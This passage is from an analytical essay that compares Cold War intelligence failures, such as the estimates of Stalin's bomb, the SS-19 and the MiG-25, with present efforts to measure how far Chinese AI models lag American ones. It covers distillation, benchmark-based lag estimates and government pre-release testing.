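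American analysts watching China may have a harder time. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models. Delaney notes that tracking a rival's current work is far easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. Predicting those effects is again the step from capability to national strength, and access to the laboratory does little to help with it.

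Deterrence by sabotage makes exceptional demands on intelligence. A government would have to judge, perhaps to within months, when a rival will gain a capability that nobody yet has, and a mistake could start a war. Judging by their record on future weapons, the Cold War agencies could not have done this either. Arnold's objections are therefore strong against a policy that needs such precision, but weaker against using estimates for slower decisions, such as how much to spend on research.

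Some strategists prefer policies that depend less on intelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, however AI progresses. A government that followed their advice would still need to know roughly what those forces could do, but an error of a year in its estimates would matter much less than it would to a government planning sabotage.

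## The view that missiles are the wrong Cold War comparison

Most arguments for or against the Cold War analogy compare AI with missiles. But missiles became one of the easier things to estimate once satellites could photograph their launch sites. American agencies had far more trouble assessing secret research, laboratories that looked civilian, and qualities that photographs couldn't show. AI may be more like these harder targets, if it resembles any Cold War target at all.

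This view draws mostly on scholarship about other subjects. Its main theoretical support is *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which studies why states limit some weapons by treaty and not others. The paper puts AI in the same class as biotechnology and cyber weapons, far from missiles, though it does not offer a theory of intelligence estimates.

### Why missiles became easy

Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed class over time.

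| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell from civilian | Long-range missiles from 1970; satellites until 1970 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Military use hard to tell from civilian | Nuclear technology; long-range rockets until 1970 | Biotechnology from 1953; cyber weapons; satellites from 1970 |

The bottom right cell is their dead zone for arms control. Integration matters mainly to treaty negotiators, but distinguishability also matters to intelligence analysts.

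Long-range rockets appear twice in the table. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program and its missiles, and when the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground to tell the two apart. By the early 1970s the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened silos. American analysts could then easily tell them apart, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute mostly to these changes rather than to better satellites. At about the same time, spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviets suspected the American space shuttle of being a weapon.

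Military use of a technology can therefore become easier or harder to detect as users change the technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect military use of AI to stay hard to detect, because the signs of it would be in the code.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the analysts' forecast became less accurate as they studied the question further. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they narrowed the range towards its later end.

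The analysts could see almost nothing of the program itself. Its sites were deep inside the country, and the interior ministry controlled them. Many of the analysts had worked on the American bomb project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers. But by March 1948 the CIA's field officers believed that no useful scientific information was getting out.

So the analysts reasoned from supplies. A bomb program needs a great deal of uranium, and prewar geological surveys showed little good ore on Soviet territory. Evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, contradicted the surveys. The plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. In January 1947 a source there reported shipments of 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could have produced up to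 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to imply two large reactors for making plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb, but the known ore could not have supplied them. They trusted the ore figures and concluded that the program was going badly. In fact the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

In what the same analysts considered the worst case, Soviet scientists would move as fast as the Americans had. That made January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb, about four months after the Soviet test actually took place. Worst-case estimates usually err by making a rival too strong, but this one made the Soviets too weak because it also relied on mirror-imaging, taking American speed as the maximum.

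By July 1949 the agencies had firmer evidence, but it pointed them towards the wrong type of reactor. The Soviets needed a reactor that used either very pure graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A State Department memo on that month's estimate reports definite proof of a large heavy-water program and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. With heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have had enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The memo's author, R. Gordon Arneson, did not rule out graphite, and he gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date because of signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

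The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor in the Urals that the CIA did not know about, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The head of the Soviet program told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The heavy-water program did exist, but it did not determine when the bomb was ready.

Historians explain the failure in several ways. Vince Houghton, in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, blames mirror-imaging. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, asked industrialists how long the Soviets would need. The president of DuPont said that his company had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies to build one plant, and that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar one, even with the basic plans. Groves settled on 20 years for a bomb. According to Jackson's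 summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton puts more weight on organisation in a later book, since American nuclear intelligence had worked well against Germany when Groves controlled all of it. Steury adds that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb.

Research at a private AI laboratory is more like the Soviet atomic bomb project than a missile force. A laboratory's chips, like Soviet ore, are an incomplete guide to its progress. An outsider may learn of one promising line of research while another they don't know about produces the result. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet bomb within days of its test. A successful training run leaves no debris, so if the developer keeps the model private, analysts can remain mistaken for much longer.

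### Weapons research in civilian institutes

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then enlarged its program to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for civilian. Satellites were little help in detecting the program, because the agents are microscopic and a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory.

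American agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. The National Intelligence Council produced a special estimate on the subject, *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), and an interagency memorandum released by the CIA addresses a Soviet effort to develop warfare agents with advanced biotechnology. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned the public in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). But outsiders lacked a reliable picture of the program's size and organisation. That began to change in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

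Defectors from the Soviet biological weapons program could describe its laboratories far better than its war plans. According to a National Defense University paper, the information came from people who had worked in Biopreparat, the program's civilian arm. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to learn about high-level decisions, such as the order for the Ministry of Defense to work out how to use the weapons.

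An agency trying to find out how China's armed forces use AI could have the same trouble. A company's engineers may know exactly what their model can do without knowing how a military customer uses it. The comparison is weaker for the models themselves, because AI companies have real civilian customers, while Biopreparat's civilian appearance hid a banned program.

### The accuracy of Soviet missiles

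Even with missiles, counting answered only one question. Whether the missiles could destroy underground silos depended on their accuracy. The usual measure of this is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads would fall. If a warhead destroys a silo anywhere within a distance R, and the circular error probable is C, the chance that one reliable warhead succeeds is roughly

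P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

If R is 300 metres and the circular error probable is 250 metres, one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo. With an error of 400 metres, the chance is 32 percent. These distances are illustrative, but they show why accuracy mattered so much. An analyst could count every missile correctly and still misjudge the damage they could do by a factor of two.

The SS-19, a Soviet missile with six warheads, entered service in the mid-1970s. American analysts could count its silos, track its test flights and intercept some of the data it transmitted. They could not be sure exactly where the crews had aimed, so they had to infer much of the missile's error from what they knew of its guidance system. By the end of the decade, many officials feared that the SS-19 and the larger SS-18 could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In 1985, the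 CIA concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than it had believed.

Small differences in quality can matter as much in AI. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 98 percent per step, it will finish only about 13 percent of the time. A count of chips, companies or models would not reveal this difference. Someone with access to the model could measure it, however, and would know the right answers, whereas the missile analysts did not know exactly where Soviet missiles were aimed.

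### The MiG-25

The Soviet Union displayed the MiG-25 at an air show in 1967, and the jet later set speed and altitude records. It had large wings and two enormous engines, and many Western analysts took it for an agile long-range fighter that might outclass anything the United States had.

On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American and Japanese specialists took the aircraft apart before Japan sent it back. They found an airframe made mostly of steel, with far less titanium than they had expected, and a radar that used vacuum tubes. Flying at top speed was liable to wreck the engines. The MiG-25 was a capable interceptor, built to climb quickly and attack high-flying aircraft, but it turned badly and could not fly very far.

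The records were genuine, but the analysts wrongly assumed that an aircraft so good at one thing must be good at the others. It would be easy to make the same mistake about an AI model with a remarkable benchmark score. Examining the aircraft could show the analysts only what the Soviets had already built, so they learned about the planned improved version from Belenko.

The Soviet Union had chosen to show the MiG-25's speed and keep its weaknesses secret. Green and Long study such choices in *Conceal or Reveal?*. A state that reveals a secret capability may gain political advantage, but it also helps its rival prepare against that capability. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated or if the rival may not be able to counter it. The hardest cases are what the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in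 Deterrence* calls clandestine capabilities, which work only while they stay secret.

If states behave this way, the AI capabilities a rival shows are a poor sample of what it has. A state would have good reason to hide a model that could find unknown flaws in an enemy's software, because the enemy could repair the flaws once it learned of them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also describes how a state can reveal part of a capability so that its competitors waste money on defences against something they only partly understand. The theory fits governments better than companies, because a company may publish a capability that its government would have preferred to hide if customers will pay for it.

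### How well agencies tracked foreign nuclear programs

Four cases are too few to show how often the agencies failed, especially since these four are famous partly because somebody was wrong. Research on the spread of nuclear weapons covers more cases, and in it the agencies did better than the story of Stalin's bomb would suggest.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, compared Cold War assessments of nuclear programs by American, British, East German and West German intelligence agencies. By his count, the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. After 1960, the agencies underestimated programs ten times as often as they overestimated them.

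The political scientist Alexander Montgomery reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery studied American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. An early paper from this research, *Misunderestimation* (2006), traces the errors mainly to policy, in that analysts' conclusions tended to follow what their government already thought of a country.

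The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bollfrass counted estimates and Montgomery counted countries. Suppose an agency writes ten estimates on each of 20 countries. It is right every time about the 18 that do nothing surprising and wrong every time about the other two. Then 90 percent of its estimates are right, but it has missed both of the countries that mattered. For a government mainly worried about one rival in AI, Montgomery's way of counting is more relevant.

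Some of his verdicts are open to doubt, however. In 2010 he doubted American warnings about a North Korean uranium-enrichment program, but that November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant full of centrifuges. The accuracy of a list of countries with the greatest nuclear potential can be just as hard to judge. The National Security Archive (2005) reports that analysts in the 1950s named France, China, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel. Only three of the six built nuclear weapons, but the analysts had claimed only that the countries had potential, and had noted that many of them faced obstacles.

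There is also evidence that agencies can improve. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines close to 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. About 80 percent of those Miller could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s, and he attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures.

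The patterns in the errors are less encouraging for AI. Good Authority's article reports that agencies did worse on larger and more complex programs, and that collecting more information did not seem to compensate. They also did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, although shipments ought to be easy to follow. They did better where international inspectors had strong powers. China's AI industry is large and complex, it has relied heavily on foreign chips, and no inspectors visit it. If the nuclear pattern carries over, agencies will probably judge it less accurately than they judged most nuclear programs.

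### Copying and buying

Even the harder Cold War cases differ from AI in a basic way. People can copy an AI model at almost no cost or rent one by the month, which nobody could do with an atomic bomb, a germ-warfare institute, a guidance system or a MiG-25.

A thief who takes an AI model's weights has the working model itself, whereas stealing the knowledge behind a Cold War weapon only helped a rival build one. Soviet spying on the American bomb project saved the Soviets a year or two, according to the National Security Archive, but they still had to mine the uranium and build the reactor. The specialists who dismantled Belenko's aircraft learned a great deal about it, but that did not give them a second one. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that military technology will spread once its owner reveals it. That risk is more immediate with AI, because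 distillation needs only the model's answers.

This ease of access helps the analyst. The West had to wait nine years after the air show for a pilot to deliver a MiG-25, while anyone with an account can try a commercial AI model the day it goes on sale. But the rival's engineers can open accounts too, and they may close part of the gap before the analyst finishes measuring it.

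## Fast copying: whether a measured lead lasts long enough to matter

Some Cold War leads lasted long enough for analysts to write an estimate and officials to act on it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, just over four years later. American missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at its own target, entered service in 1970, about five years before their Soviet counterparts. A six-month delay would have taken up about an eighth of the first lead and a tenth of the second.

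Leads in AI have been much shorter. Epoch AI calculates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. So six months after analysts write a report on Chinese models, Chinese developers have typically almost reached the level American developers held at the time of the report.

### How capability spreads

Developers can learn from one another in at least five ways, and none of them gives the follower everything.

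| Route | What the follower gets | What the follower still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | An idea, and evidence that it works | Chips, data and the skill to carry it out |
| Staff who change employers | Unwritten know-how, including what failed | The old employer's code, data and computers |
| Open weights | A whole model, ready to run or train further | Chips to run it, and usually the data and some of the methods behind it |
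| Distillation | Selected skills, in the form of worked examples | Chips for training, and a stronger model to learn from next time |
| Theft of weights | A whole model, perhaps one its developer has never released | Chips to run it, and the methods for building its successor |

Sometimes a follower needs little more than proof that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, but did not publish most of the method. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way. The US and Chinese governments are now in a dispute that is partly about how much of R1 came from DeepSeek's own engineering and how much from American models' answers.

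Capability also spreads from China to the United States. Hsiao (July 2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Unlike a Soviet missile, which never added to the American arsenal, a good Chinese open-weight model can add to what American companies can do.

Theft of model weights would distort an estimate of the lag the most. It could cut the lag to zero overnight. A thief who wanted to keep the theft secret would not submit the stolen model to a public benchmark, so analysts would keep testing the thief's own released models and reporting a lag of several months. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts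 to steal technology.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation leaves more evidence than theft does, because the follower has to query the stronger model many times. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team paid for each answer once and could reuse it without limit. But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

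In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many requests went through resellers and grey-market proxies, which hid where the requests came from. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

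In their summary, the agencies write that distillation makes development significantly faster, but they don't give the number of months, which an estimator most needs to know. Some of their dates are also puzzling. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But three of the 12 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, and at least eight came out after the first version of R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, so the charge could still be right, but the list does little to explain how DeepSeek built the original R1, which surprised Washington.

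The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, it would have had at most 37 days to do this. K3 still fell short of Fable 5. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement.

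Two Chinese ministries answered the US distillation accusations rather differently. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

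A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither has published evidence showing how much each factor contributed. scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress and found that Chinese developors had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could other factors, because followers know which direction to take, can train for the best-known tests, and look faster if the analyst examines only the two fastest companies.

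Today's seven-month lag is consistent with Chinese developers progressing mostly by copying American models or mostly through their own engineering, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If copying explains most of their progress, Chinese developers will stay behind the best American model they can reach, and will fall further behind if American companies shut them out. If their own engineering explains most of it, they could catch up with American developers and then overtake them.

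### How to measure the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures how long it has been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. This lag has ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

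The seven-month average predates the Chinese models of 2026. Epoch AI has since published scores for models released up to August, and applying the same rule to them gives these results:

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Points behind the best American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 30 March | Kimi K2.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| 18 May | Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 5.9 |
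| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The measured lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It fell by nearly three months when Moonshot's K3 appeared on the night of 15 July, but Moonshot had been building K3 while the measured lag was growing. An analyst can therefore correctly report a lag of four months or seven, depending on the date they choose for the comparison.

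Small errors in the scores also make a large difference to the measured lag. If K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag on release would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for K3's score is about five points wide, which allows a lag of anywhere from 2.8 to 5.3 months if the American scores are held fixed.

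One remedy is to fit a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. In July, scaling01 did this with a preliminary score for K3 and got a lag of about six months. The result depends less on the latest release, though it will be slow to show a real change of pace. The choice of index matters even more. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more weight to short coding tasks and to agents, the lag just after K3's release was only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

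All these figures are backward-looking and measure how long ago American developers had what Chinese developers have now. A government preparing for a new capability needs a forecast of when a rival will have what its own side has now. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01's trend line for China projected a match in March 2027, 11 months later. That lag is about twice the backward-looking figure, and much less certain because it is a forecast.

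Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This roughly compares China with the United States, since most leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average from January to late May 2026. That estimate counted an open model as having caught up even if it came out ahead in only 5 percent of the simulations Epoch AI used to allow for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and some companies do not release their best closed models.

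### Estimates from autumn 2026

By the autumn, observers disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese models was growing. In early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that chip controls, China's still immature chips and the American crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

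Between those two articles, Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version but ranks twelfth on the new one. 祁 still thinks the new test is fairer, because it shows weaknesses that older benchmarks missed. This fits Epoch AI's finding about private benchmarks. But nobody can convert the 18-point gap into months until enough older models have been scored on the new version.

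### A report six months old

Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, or about 7 points every 180 days. Suppose analysts test the best open Chinese model and find it 8 points behind the best closed American one. That was the average gap in early 2026, and about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Their report reaches a decision-maker 180 days later. If Chinese developers have kept pace, their best open model now scores about 7 points higher than the one tested, which puts it about 1 point below the best American model at the time of the test.

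On 27 January 2026, the best Chinese score was 148.2. By 16 July it was 157.3, higher than any American model had scored in January. An official relying on the January figure would have been preparing for a much weaker model.

The lag in that report would have stayed far more accurate than the score. It was 5.7 months in January, and over the next seven months it stayed between about four and eight. American analysts can therefore update an old report by looking up what the best American models could do four to eight months ago and expecting the best Chinese models to be at about that level now. Cold War analysts also used the American program as a guide to the Soviet one, but they assumed the two were similar and could not check, whereas the lag in AI has been measured for several years.

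The lag could still change, since nobody has established what keeps it in place. Even if it stays the same in months, the gap in ability can grow. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI's index was rising by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag amounted to 3.5 points. At the present pace, the same lag amounts to about 8 points.

### Judging Chinese AI in absolute terms

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges governments to rely less on the gap between American and Chinese models. It proposes judging Chinese systems by what they can do, and above all by whether they have crossed thresholds that endanger American security. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat whether or not an American model is better. Policy based on rankings, the report argues, encourages "complacency when the U.S. lead grows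 and defeatism when the gap narrows".

This is good advice for anyone defending against these systems, because a company under attack gains little from knowing that the attacker's model is seven months behind. But an absolute measure goes out of date faster than a relative one, as the January example shows, so it is useful only if it arrives quickly. In June 2026, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release. By then, the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

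Some decisions still require relative measures, such as judging whether chip controls are slowing China down. Defenders can also use them as a warning. If American testers find that a new American model has crossed a dangerous threshold, past lags suggest that a Chinese model will cross it four to 14 months later. This estimate is rough because the lag varies by skill. scaling01 judged K3 comparable to the best American models at coding, but found it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older, on a test of advanced mathematics.

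### What would settle the question

The crackdown on distillation may show how much the lag depends on copying. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation and the lag grows past nine or ten months and stays there through the next round of Chinese releases, copying was probably a large part of what had kept it short. But in November Washington also announced tighter limits on chip sales to China, which could lengthen the lag too. Researchers could run a better experiment by training two copies of the same open-weight model, one with American models' answers and one without, and comparing the results. That would measure the benefit of copying directly, though only for models and methods available to outsiders.

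An agency could more easily test whether its estimates can keep up. Twice a year, it could publish the score it expects the best Chinese model to reach in six months, with a range, and later compare the forecast with the result. If most results fell within a range of a few points, officials could safely use a six-month-old report after adjusting it. Otherwise, the agency would have to test new models within days of their release or warn readers that its figures are out of date.

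## Private companies as the developers: who knows what exists

Analysts measure a capability lag by comparing models that companies have put on sale or posted for download, which is possible only because AI companies want people to know what they have built. Soviet missile builders had one customer, the Soviet state, and no reason to tell anyone else about their work. AI companies need customers, investors and recruits, so they announce their models, publish prices and publicize test scores, and the larger ones report what they spend. For example, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years and that Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The CIA had no trustworthy figure of this kind for Soviet weapons and spent decades estimating one from the number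 of weapons and what each would have cost to make.

A developer may also hold back a finished model while it tests the model, makes it cheaper to run or uses it for research. Its best released model is therefore a lower bound on what it has. This is true of American companies too, so a US agency that wants to compare the two countries also has to find out what its own side can do. Cold War agencies had less trouble assessing their own side because the US government had ordered and paid for every American missile.

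### How unreleased models change the lag

Suppose American developers release their best model *a* months after they first have it working, and Chinese developers wait *c* months. If the lag between released models is *L* months, and all three numbers hold steady, the lag between the best models each side actually has is

private lag = L + a − c

Suppose Chinese companies release models seven months after American companies release comparable ones. If American companies wait four months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, the private lag is ten months. If the Americans wait one month and the Chinese four, the private lag is four months. These delays are illustrative, but test scores for released models would look the same in both cases.

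The American delay is not zero. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart that includes an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this model is a further step beyond GPT-6.2, which the company had just released. Comparable evidence about Chinese companies is much harder to find. The formula also fails for any model that a company uses internally and never releases.

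### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, as Mok notes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. DeepSeek's low reported costs had made investors wonder how many chips advanced AI needed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump said it should be a wake-up call.

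Much about DeepSeek was already public. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, gives several examples. In 2023, Chinese media had run glowing profiles describing the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, towards computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024.

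Some of these signs are more convincing in hindsight than they would have been at the time. Many startups talk about AGI, and office size is a poor guide to the quality of a language model. DeepSeek's earlier models were much better evidence, because people could try them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had written about V3 and its limited computing budget a month before the panic.

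The timing should not have surprised U.S. officials either. The Washington Times (2025) cites Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. According to Mulligan, OpenAI had not expected DeepSeek to be first. The officials had a good estimate of the lag but were still surprised, because the estimate did not identify which competitor would catch up.

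It is hard to know which Chinese company to watch because there are so many candidates. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, whereas the American frontier is largely a contest among three. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI. Gul argues that this dispersion "widens the surface area of strategic surprise". It matters more to someone deciding which laboratory to watch than to someone who only needs the best Chinese score.

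### Why US analysts could not simply ask

American engineers were probably the people best able to judge what DeepSeek had done, but according to The Cipher Brief, intelligence analysts face onerous hurdles before contacting them. The agencies treat an approach to a US company as "foreign intelligence collection", which requires rigorous review, even if the analyst only wants to understand a technique in a published paper. The article calls these limits outdated and largely self-imposed, and says the agencies still devote most of their effort to traditional security threats. It recommends regular net assessments of important technologies that draw on private expertise.

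Rules of this kind also protect Americans from their own intelligence services, which is a good reason not to drop them altogether. Easier conversations with companies would not always give analysts more accurate information, because an AI company has a commercial interest in how Washington sees its Chinese competitors, much as the Air Force had a stake in estimates of Soviet bombers. Analysts could allow for that by asking several companies the same technical question and keeping the answers separate from the companies' views on policy.

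### Whether the agencies were surprised

Another reading is that investors and politicians were surprised but specialists were not. An Advisor Perspectives column (2025) argues that DeepSeek "didn't come out of nowhere" and had quietly released impressive models in 2024. Nvidia's share price soon recovered most of its loss, which suggests that at least some of the alarm was an overreaction. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) groups the administration with the surprised investors, but President Trump had taken office the day R1 came out, so his new team's surprise is weak evidence about what the agencies knew.

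However, the surprise went beyond the markets. Senior Biden administration officials said DeepSeek had caught them unprepared, according to The Cipher Brief, and Mulligan said it stunned people in government and industry. The article infers that the agencies had given no adequate warning. This is plausible, but any warning would have been classified, and officials can be surprised by something their own analysts have told them. In March 1957, for example, US agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year, but the launch of Sputnik in October still shocked the United States.

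The public evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. Specialists knew that DeepSeek was good, but few people with the power to act had understood what that implied, and more spying would not have fixed this.

### What Washington sees of American companies

The US government depends on arrangements with AI companies to learn what American models can do before their release. In May 2026 CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

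On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It required agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had said 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order also created a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks and determines whether they count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency, which spies on China, helps to run the benchmark, so it should also learn something about the American models it needs to compare with Chinese ones.

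By its own terms, the order creates no mandatory licence. Yet on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on.

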